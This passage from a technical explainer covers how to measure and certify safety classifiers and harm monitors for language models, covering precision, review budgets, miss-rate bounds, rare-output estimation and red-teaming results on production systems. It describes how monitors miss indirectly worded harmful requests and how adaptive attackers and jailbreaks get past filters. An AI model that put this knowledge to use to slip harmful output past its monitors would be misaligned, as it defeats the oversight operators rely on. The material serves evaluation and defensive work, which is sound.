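Another disadvantage of average precision is that it depends on the share of harmful items in the test set. Random scores have an average precision about equal to that share. Results in *TRACE* show how confusing this can be. The paper tests several detectors on Qwen3-8B's responses to prompts from two datasets. Harmful responses make up 16.5% of the WildGuard test set and 53.3% of the S-Eval test set.

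| Detector | AUC, WildGuard | AUC, S-Eval | Average precision, WildGuard | Average precision, S-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffMean, a simple linear score | 0.851 | 0.806 | 0.489 | 0.770 |
| Kelp, which monitors the model's internal states | 0.980 | 0.962 | 0.894 | 0.970 |
| TRACE's own detector | 0.975 | 0.984 | 0.891 | 0.986 |

DiffMean and Kelp have a lower AUC on S-Eval than on WildGuard, but a higher average precision. S-Eval's larger share of harmful responses could alone explain the higher precision. Suppose a classifier's scores are normally distributed, with the same variance for harmful and harmless responses, and its AUC is 0.85 on both datasets. Its average precision would be about 0.58 at WildGuard's share of harmful responses and 0.86 at S-Eval's.

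We can compare such results by recalculating average precision for a prevalence $\pi$ that we choose. We put $\pi$ and the detection and false-alarm rates at each threshold into the precision formula, then average the resulting precisions by the usual step method. Abbasi and colleagues credit this method to Siblini and colleagues, who call the result calibrated average precision.

Take the three harmful prompts that scored 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and the four benign ones that scored 0.8, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1.

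| Threshold | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Precision in the test (43% harmful) | Precision at 1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1/3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 2/3 | 1/4 | 0.667 | 0.026 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 1/4 | 0.750 | 0.039 |
| Average | | | 0.806 | 0.355 |

Nearly all the reweighted value comes from the top prompt, which has a precision of 1 only because none of the four benign prompts scored higher. In a small test, harmful items that score above every benign one keep a precision of 1 however low we set the prevalence. Abbasi and colleagues stopped at a prevalence of 1% because their test pool was too small for lower ones.

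Their results show why reweighting is better than removing harmful items to reach the desired prevalence. An earlier version of their study removed items, and its interval at 2% prevalence was 2.46 times as wide for the regression on behaviour and tool names. Reweighting keeps every harmful item, but it assumes that the items within each class resemble those in deployment. Reweighting WildGuard and S-Eval to the same prevalence would not make their prompts equally difficult.

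A classifier with a higher AUC can have lower average precision when harm is rare. On AgentDrift, AlignmentCheck with Llama had an AUC of 0.856, compared with 0.830 for the regression on behaviour. But when the results were reweighted to a prevalence of 2%, its average precision was 0.089, compared with 0.152 for the regression. Random scores would get about 0.02.

### A fixed number of reviews

Review teams often have a fixed capacity rather than a fixed false-alarm rate. Suppose 100 of our million prompts are harmful and a team can read only the 500 with the highest scores. Under the normal model with an AUC of 0.99, it would find about 49 of the harmful prompts. With a perfect ranking it would find all 100, but they would still be only a fifth of what it read.

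Gulati and Wunder connect the AUC to this situation in their study of language models judging their own maths answers. The team reviews the share $b$ of answers that look most suspicious, and $R_b$ is the share of all wrong answers that it finds. Wrong answers play the part of harmful items, so $\pi$ is the share of answers that are wrong. Averaged over every budget from 0 to 100%,

$$\int_0^1 R_b\,db=\frac{\pi}{2}+(1-\pi)\,\mathrm{AUC}.$$

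The formula above follows from the average position of a random wrong answer in the queue. On average, half of the other wrong answers and a share $1-\mathrm{AUC}$ of the right answers are ahead of it, so its average position, as a share of the queue, is $\frac{\pi}{2}+(1-\pi)(1-\mathrm{AUC})$. The team finds the wrong answer at every budget beyond its position, so the average of $R_b$ is one minus this average position, which simplifies to the formula.

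When errors are rare, the AUC is almost exactly the share of errors found, averaged over every possible number of outputs reviewed. Most of those numbers are far larger than a review team could handle.

For Qwen2.5 on the GSM8K maths problems, AUC gave no reason to prefer a probe on the judge's internal states to the judge's own probability. The probability had an AUC of 0.873 and the probe had 0.858, a difference well within sampling error. But with a 5% budget, the probe found 40.2% of the errors and the probability found 30.8%. In a queue of 66 answers, that is about 43 errors with the probe and 33 with the probability.

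Across three models and two datasets, the probe found 1.3 to 22.5 percentage points more of the errors at a 5% budget. Two of the other cases show how much the error rate affects a review queue.

| Model and dataset | Share of answers wrong | Judge's AUC | Errors found by the judge at a 5% budget | Share of the judge's queue that was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, GSM8K | 6.1% | 0.848 | 26.3% | 32% |
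| Llama 3.1, MATH | 49.4% | 0.696 | 8.0% | 79% |

Llama had the lower AUC, but its queue contained far more errors because half of its answers were wrong. The queue held only 8.0% of all Llama's errors because a 5% budget could cover at most about a tenth of them.

With a fixed budget, the share of errors found also determines the error rate among the answers that nobody reviews:

$$\text{remaining error rate}=\pi\,\frac{1-R_b}{1-b}.$$

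For Qwen2.5 on GSM8K, this is 5.1% with the probe and 5.9% with the judge's probability, compared with 8.1% before any review. These errors are much more common than most harmful outputs, so the figures don't transfer directly to safety filters. The probe's advantage also depended on the budget, and was no longer clear at 20% for either Gemma 3 or Qwen2.5 on GSM8K.

### False alarms over a conversation

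A filter that checks every message has many chances to interrupt a harmless conversation. If each message has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 40% over ten messages and 64% over twenty. To keep that chance at 1% over ten messages, the operator would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% per message.

Messages in one conversation are rarely independent. A user who asks ten questions about toxicology may set off the filter several times, while most other users never do. This correlation lowers the share of conversations with any false alarm but concentrates the alarms on the same people.

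Some evidence suggests that longer texts produce more false alarms. *TRACE* compares two streaming detectors that check a response at every token, and most of their false alarms on S-Eval were in the longest fifth of safe responses. Tuzhykov found false alarms on 3.1% of harmless conversations and 1.0% of harmless single messages. However, the service received each conversation as one text, and the conversations may have been harder to classify for reasons other than length.

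Checking whole conversations also changes the prevalence. Suppose 1 message in 10,000 is harmful, every conversation has ten messages, and no conversation has more than one harmful message. Then 1 conversation in 1,000 contains harm. If the filter independently flags 1% of harmless messages and 83% of harmful ones, it flags at least one message in 84% of harmful conversations and 9.6% of harmless ones. The precision is 0.9%, close to the 0.8% for single messages, so precision alone doesn't show that the system now interrupts almost a tenth of harmless conversations.

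### Second checks and milder responses

One way to deal with false alarms is to check each alert again before acting on it. Anthropic screens every exchange with a classifier that uses little compute, and sends only the flagged exchanges to a more accurate one. The first classifier can then have a higher false-alarm rate without causing more refusals.

In our example, the first filter flags 83 harmful prompts and 9,999 benign ones. If a second classifier also flags 90% of those harmful prompts and 1% of the benign ones, about 75 correct alerts and 100 false ones remain, and precision rises from 0.8% to 43%. However, benign prompts that the first filter misclassified are probably harder for the second classifier too. If it flags 20% of them, about 2,000 false alerts remain and precision is only 3.6%. The second classifier's false-alarm rate should therefore be measured on benign prompts that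 the first filter flagged, not on ordinary traffic.

An operator can also accept low precision if a false alarm does little damage. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, knowing that most affected users would have legitimate questions. When a classifier flagged a question, a less capable model answered it instead. A later update reduced these switches by about 85% in the company's tests. If all the switches it removed had been false alarms, precision would have risen almost sevenfold, for example from 1% to 6.7%.

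## What it takes to certify reliability on rare harmful outputs

An operator who has set a threshold still needs to know how many harmful outputs will reach users. If the model gives one reply to each prompt, the expected number is

$$N\times\pi\times c\times M_c.$$

Here $N$ is the number of prompts, $\pi$ is the share that are harmful, $c$ is the chance that the model complies with a harmful prompt, and $M_c$ is the filter's miss rate among the harmful prompts the model complies with.

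Suppose 100 of a million prompts are harmful, the model complies with 10 of the 100, and a prompt filter misses 10 of the 100. If the misses are unrelated to compliance, we expect one harmful output to get through. If the filter misses exactly the 10 prompts that the model complies with, all 10 harmful outputs get through, as many as with no filter. If it misses only prompts that the model refuses, none get through. The AUC can be the same in all three cases, because it depends only on the scores and labels of the prompts.

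A high AUC does set a loose limit on harmful outputs. Every harmful output that gets through comes from a missed prompt, so $cM_c$ can't exceed the overall miss rate. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, an AUC of 0.999 guarantees an overall miss rate of at most 10%, or at most 10 harmful outputs in our example, which is as many as the model would have produced with no filter.

### Misses where the model complies

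In practice, filters tend to miss the same prompts that models answer. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) took 647 harmful requests from three benchmarks and worded each in three ways that asked for the same thing but stated the harm more or less plainly. Google's Gemma-4-31B-IT replied eight times to each wording. It complied at least once with 12 requests in the bluntest wording, 71 in the intermediate wording and 340 in the least direct wording.

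Karne set each monitor's threshold to flag 1% of 10,000 benign chats. The table gives results for the least direct wording. The last column covers the 344 requests that the model refused in their bluntest form but answered in a milder one.

| Monitor | AUC | Detection, requests the model refused | Detection, requests the model answered | Missed and answered, of 344 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 0.86 | 63% | 55% | 153 |
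| WildGuard | 0.96 | 63% | 47% | 177 |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.85 | 55% | 26% | 245 |
| Attention probe | 0.92 | 71% | 22% | 259 |
| Latent Guard | 0.83 | 66% | 24% | 261 |
| Linear probe | 0.91 | 67% | 21% | 270 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.70 | 26% | 4% | 321 |

The attention probe has a higher AUC than gpt-oss-safeguard and catches more of the requests the model refuses. But it catches less than half as many of the requests the model answers, which are the ones that need a filter.

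The milder wording still led to harmful answers. Two automatic graders compared the answers with the original wording, and both found at least one harmful answer for 297 of the 344 requests.

Karne attributes this to the model and the monitors both treating blunt wording as a sign of harm. To test this, Karne shifted Qwen3Guard's internal state in the direction that separates blunt from indirect wording, without changing the text. The guard then flagged 100% of answered requests, up from 26%. A shift calculated from harmless requests alone worked nearly as well, so the guard was responding largely to the wording. Training the guard on both harmful and harmless requests in all three wordings raised its detection of answered requests from 24% to 89%.

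This also makes it risky to multiply the miss rates of two filters. Two filters that each miss 10% would together miss 1% only if their misses were independent. Karne found that 15 of the 21 pairs of monitors missed the same requests more often than expected under independence. Karne also tested flagging a request whenever either monitor in a pair flagged it. With the total false-alarm rate held to 1%, this never beat the best single monitor.

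### Harm monitors on 15 models

In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) asked how much a monitor catches beyond what the model already refuses. They tested 15 open models from Meta, Alibaba, Google and AI2 on 1,712 harmful and 536 benign prompts, reworded to make harmful ones look more innocent or benign ones more alarming.

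They treated each model's refusals as a detector of harmful prompts. The median model refused 32.1% of the harmful prompts and 4.5% of the benign ones. For each model, they then set the monitor's threshold to flag the same number of benign prompts as the model had refused. Because the false alarms match, we can compare the shares of harmful prompts that the model and the monitor caught.

The main monitor was Latent Guard, which compares a model's internal state on a prompt with its average states on known harmful and harmless prompts. The state was read at the end of the user's request and at the last position before the model's reply. All figures are medians over the 15 models.

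| Detector | AUC | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own refusals | none | 32.1% |
| Latent Guard, end of request | 0.62 | 22.5% |
| Latent Guard, just before the reply | 0.779 | 43.9% |
| Linear probe, end of request | 0.809 | 31.5% |
| Classifier using word frequencies | 0.75 | 23.9% |
| Classifier using sentence embeddings | 0.794 | 32.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.811 | 39.5% |

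The linear probe had a higher AUC than Latent Guard's reading just before the reply, but caught 12 percentage points fewer harmful prompts. Before the rewording, every activation monitor had an AUC of at least 0.998 on held-out prompts from the same sources as the training data, so those AUCs did not predict these results.

Latent Guard's advantage just before the reply looks useful until we split the harmful prompts by what the model did with them. The median detection rate was 94% for prompts that the model refused and 18% for those it answered. Let $r$ be the share of harmful prompts that the model refuses, and $d_r$ and $d_a$ the monitor's detection rates on refused and answered prompts. The monitor's gain over the refusals is

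$$-r(1-d_r)+(1-r)d_a.$$

The first term is the amount lost by missing prompts the model refused, and the second is the amount added by catching prompts the model answered.

| Model | Harmful prompts refused | Monitor's detection, refused | Monitor's detection, answered | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 32.1% | 94% | 27% | +16.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 31.5% | 96% | 18% | +11.1 |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 59.2% | 97% | 21% | +6.5 |
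| Qwen2.5-3B | 28.1% | 87% | 10% | +3.9 |
| Llama-3-8B | 63.7% | 88% | 12% | −3.1 |

Across all 15 models, detection ranged from 79% to 97% on refused prompts and from 10% to 27% on answered ones. The gain was clearly positive in 12 models and clearly negative in none.

However, 18% is not the detection rate for harmful outputs, because the team counted any reply without certain stock refusal phrases as an answer. When they had a language model read 135 such "answers" to harmful prompts from three of the models, only 13 gave harmful help. Most of the others were partial or sanitised answers, or refusals in different words. So we don't know how often the monitor catches the prompts that produce harmful replies. Karne's study is better evidence here because its labels came from judging the replies and were checked by human annotators, but its main results concern a single model.

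The team also tested whether the monitor was scoring the request itself or predicting the model's refusal, using prompts that one model refused and another answered. If both models' monitors scored only the text, neither should favour its own model's decision. The statistic they used to measure this is zero when the two monitors give the same scores. For Latent Guard, it was 0.05 at the end of the request and 0.42 just before the reply. For the model's own probability of opening with a refusal, it was 0.49.

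Across 38 combinations of monitor, training set and position, every one that clearly beat the model's refusals had a value of at least 0.25. These monitors are useful for predicting a refusal early, but they are a poor independent check because they miss many of the same cases the model misses.

A filter can also fail at its threshold while its ranking hardly changes. No type of rewording lowered Llama Guard 3's AUC by more than 0.03. But after one type, the filter flagged only 11% of the requests it had flagged in their original wording.

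### How many harmful examples a bound needs

If we fix the threshold in advance and test $n$ independent harmful examples, we can put an exact upper bound on the miss rate. Suppose the true miss rate is $M$. The chance of seeing no misses is $(1-M)^n$. Any $M$ that makes this chance less than 5% is too large to be plausible, so the 95% upper bound is

$$M\le 1-0.05^{1/n}.$$

A bound of 1% requires $0.99^n\le0.05$, which first holds at $n=299$. A bound of 0.1% takes 2,995 examples. In general, the bound is about $3/n$.

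If the classifier misses $k$ examples, the upper bound is the miss rate at which it would have a 5% chance of missing $k$ or fewer. The table shows how many examples we need.

| Upper bound on the miss rate | No misses | One miss | Two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |

The bound remains sensible for a perfect result, where intervals for the AUC fail. If a classifier catches all 42 harmful items at a threshold fixed beforehand, the bound still allows a miss rate as high as 6.9%.

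To bound $M_c$, we need harmful prompts that the model answers, and a well-behaved model answers few. Gemma answered 12 of Karne's 647 bluntest requests. At that rate, a tester would need about 16,000 harmful prompts to get 299 answers.

It is easier to test the model and filter together, by sending harmful prompts to the complete system and counting a failure only if a harmful output reaches the user. This measures the product $cM_c$ directly. With no failures in 2,995 prompts, the product is at most 0.1%, so 100 harmful prompts a day would lead to at most one harmful output every ten days on average. The bound applies only to that combination of model and filter, so a new model needs a new test even if the filter stays the same.

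### Certifying the false-alarm rate

The miss rate means little unless the threshold also keeps false alarms within the operator's limit. Gao sets the threshold from benign scores, with a guarantee on the false alarm rate. The simplest version uses the highest score among $m$ independent benign units as the threshold and flags only units that score strictly above it. A unit is whatever a false alarm would interrupt. If that is a whole conversation, its score is the highest score of any message in it.

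We can derive the guarantee in three steps. Let $\alpha$ be the highest acceptable false-alarm rate.

1. Find the lowest score $s$ for which at most a share $\alpha$ of all benign units score strictly above $s$. At least a share $\alpha$ must then score $s$ or higher, since otherwise a lower value would have worked.
2. The rule breaks the limit only if the highest score in the sample is below $s$. Every one of the $m$ units must then have scored below $s$.
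3. The chance of that is at most $(1-\alpha)^m$. For 95% confidence, we need $(1-\alpha)^m\le0.05$.

For a limit of 5%, the smallest $m$ that works is 59. The same number appears in the table of miss-rate bounds because both calculations use the probability that 59 random draws in a row all miss a group with a 5% share.

We can also use a lower threshold if there are more benign units. For a 5% limit, flagging above the second-highest score takes 93 units and flagging above the third-highest takes 124, which are the table's figures for one and two misses. This is why Gao's setting with 69 benign prompts had to use the highest score, and why the one with 23 units got no threshold.

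The word "strictly" matters when there are ties. Suppose a judge scores every unit 0 or 1, and all 59 benign units get 0. The highest benign score is then 0, so flagging every unit at or above it would flag all traffic. If we flag only units strictly above it, we flag those that score 1, and we can be 95% confident that these make up at most 5% of benign units. (In our usual terms, the threshold is 1.) The proof doesn't assume that scores are distinct, so ties can make the bound conservative but can't invalidate it.

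The guarantee doesn't cover detection, because a threshold above every benign score may also be above every harmful one. We still need a separate set of harmful examples to bound the miss rate. More benign data can let us certify a lower threshold, but it won't reduce the overlap between harmful and benign scores.

### What the bounds assume

All these bounds require independent examples. If 299 harmful prompts are rewordings of 25 requests, there may be only 25 independent trials, and the upper bound on the miss rate after observing no misses is then 11.3% rather than 1%.

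The test examples must also come from the same population as the traffic in use. Gao's 10% thresholds for AgentDojo were based on enough benign units but failed to meet this requirement. Harmful examples have the same problem, which is harder to check because few harmful prompts from real use have reliable labels.

A miss rate of 1% applies to harmful prompts drawn at random, but an adaptive attacker deliberately searches for prompts the filter misses. Even someone who sends 100 independent prompts from the same population has a 63% chance of getting at least one past the filter, and someone who learns from each refusal may do better. Testing on random prompts therefore cannot bound an adaptive attacker's success, however many prompts are tested.

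A bound on the miss rate across all harmful prompts barely constrains the miss rate in a rare category. If three of the 299 examples concern biological weapons and the filter catches all three, the 95% upper bound for that category is 63%. Each grave category needs its own sample. With ten categories and a 95% bound for each, the chance that at least one bound is wrong could be as high as 50%. To keep that chance below 5% and still bound each miss rate at 1%, each category needs 528 examples without a miss, instead of 299.

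### Estimating outputs too rare to sample

A very small chance that a model will comply with a harmful request is hard to measure. A single refusal does not show that the model will always refuse, because most systems choose their words partly at random. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five models 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them when it always chose the most likely next word. With 10,000 sampled answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0%. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

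An automatic judge decided which answers were harmful, and its errors matter at this scale. If the judge marked one in 10,000 harmless answers as harmful, about 63% of requests with only harmless answers would appear to have a harmful one.

To avoid so much sampling, Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They alter the model so that it gives harmful answers more often, draw samples from the altered version, and correct for the change:

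$$\hat p=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i).$$

Here $p(x_i)$ and $q(x_i)$ are the probabilities of answer $x_i$ under the original and altered models, and $h(x_i)$ is 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 otherwise. Suppose 100 of 500 answers from the altered model are harmful, and each was 2,000 times less likely under the original. The estimate is $100\times0.0005/500$, or 1 in 10,000. In their tests, this method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling. But they found that small, innocent changes to a request could shift the probability by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording may be far off for another.

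The harmful behaviour can also depend on a rare input. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied this in language models with one, two or four layers. They estimated how often random inputs would make a chosen token the model's top prediction, for tokens with true probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000. They established these probabilities with about 4.3 billion inputs, then allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs of the model.

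Importance sampling over inputs did best, but activation extrapolation also beat ordinary sampling. Extrapolation fits a distribution to the model's internal states or outputs and extends it to values the sample never reached. One version splits each internal state into two parts and recombines parts from different inputs, which turns 65,536 samples into more than 4 billion artificial ones. Unlike importance sampling, extrapolation can give an estimate without finding any inputs that trigger the behaviour.

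*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) points out that input searches often find nothing for the rarest tokens and return an estimate of exactly zero. Recombining internal states avoids this, but it treats the two parts as independent when they may only be uncorrelated, and it tends to overestimate the probability of rare events.

Parulekar and Liu instead break a rare event into more common steps. If one state in ten reaches each of six successive levels, the estimated probability is one in a million. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, their method was more accurate than recombination on two of the three models and about as accurate on the third. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, recombination could do better because its errors were usually overestimates, which may be more useful than underestimates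 in a safety case.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) forecast how a model will behave when it receives far more queries than anyone tested. They measure each test query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that it produces the unwanted behaviour, and study how the highest of these grows with the number of queries. Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only one query in $n$ exceeds. In their model, $-\log(-\log Q(n))$ rises linearly with $\log n$, so they fit a line to the ten highest values and extend it to larger $n$.

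Suppose $Q$ is $10^{-4}$ for 100 queries and $10^{-3}$ for 1,000. The exponent's magnitude shrinks from 4 to 3, a factor of 0.75. If it shrinks by the same factor with each further tenfold increase in queries, the forecast is $10^{-2.25}$, or 0.6%, for 10,000 queries and $10^{-1.69}$, or 2.1%, for 100,000. Such a forecast is sensitive to the data. Doubling the value at 1,000 queries would raise the forecast for 100,000 to 5.9%.

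In tests on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, the forecast of the highest elicitation probability was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, while a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores was too low 72% of the time. The tests covered up to a thousandfold increase in the number of queries. All the queries came from a fixed source, so the tests did not cover changes between testing and use or attackers who adapt. The forecast can also fail if the test set is too small to show how the most dangerous queries behave.

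Any such estimate depends on which prompts it covers. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) studied excessively long and repetitive replies. They generated prompts from a precisely defined distribution, which let them compare models they could access only through prompts. Their estimates varied substantially with the choice of distribution. They present these as reference measures for comparing models and warn against reading them as rates in real use.

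These methods can improve our estimate of $c$, but we can't tell from a low $c$ how many of the remaining harmful outputs the filter catches. In principle, the same methods could estimate $cM_c$ by counting only outputs that are both harmful and unflagged. That estimate would still depend on a model of the tail or a successful search, and it would lack the guarantee that 2,995 independent tests provide.

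### Two production systems

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published tests of classifiers built for real use, and the tests measure different parts of the problem. Cunningham and colleagues ran Anthropic's system on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from December 1, 2025, to January 1, 2026. The system refused 0.05% of that traffic, including correct refusals, so false alarms made up at most 0.05%. This is strong evidence about the burden on ordinary users, but the refusal rate doesn't measure misses.

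To find misses, Anthropic paid people to attack the system by trying to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company counted a *high-risk vulnerability* when one approach got answers to more than five of the questions, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's. If we treat the attempts as independent, we can add an upper limit to each published rate.

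| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 100,000 attempts | 95% upper limit | Refusals on live traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 3.0 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 2.8 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage system | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.036% |
| Production system | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 2.4 | 0.050% |

The production system has the lowest observed rate but not the lowest upper limit, because it had the fewest attempts. If it were as vulnerable as the previous generation, there would be about a 15% chance of it having at most one of the 14 vulnerabilities found across the two systems. The attempts also aren't fully independent, since people build on what they learned earlier, and the questions and payments changed between some of the tests.

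These counts have an advantage over a miss rate on a fixed set of prompts because they reflect both the model's compliance and the classifiers' misses. An attack succeeds only if the model gives a detailed answer and the classifiers fail to stop it. The attackers can also adapt. The one vulnerability in the production system took 30 hours to find, out of an estimated 1,736 hours of work, and nobody found an approach that answered all eight questions at the required level of detail.

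That supports a claim about how much effort an attack takes for people like the participants. More skilled attackers may need less. Experts outside the paid programme found approaches to attacking the two-stage system that worked across the questions, which none of the paid participants had managed, but they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind planned to test probes for cyberattack requests to Gemini by measuring nine separate error rates instead of one overall figure. Four are false-alarm rates on unrelated benign prompts, benign security questions, longer benign exchanges and very long ordinary inputs. The other five are miss rates on short attack requests, attacks spread over several turns, attacks in very long inputs, known jailbreaks and attacks generated by an automated system. The team left some of these types out of the training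 data, and every test set differed from the data used for training and for choosing thresholds.

Separate rates let an operator see which changes in traffic would lead to more errors. A single average would have hidden how much more often the selected probe missed disguised attacks than short ones. An operator who knows the mix of traffic can also combine the rates into a weighted average, much as we combined AUCs for different types of prompt.

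But these are miss rates for prompts, whether or not Gemini would have answered them. They correspond to the overall miss rate, and $M_c$ could be higher or lower. The test sets also don't measure what happens when attackers keep adjusting to the probe, and Kramár and colleagues say their own techniques do not significantly reduce the success of such attacks.
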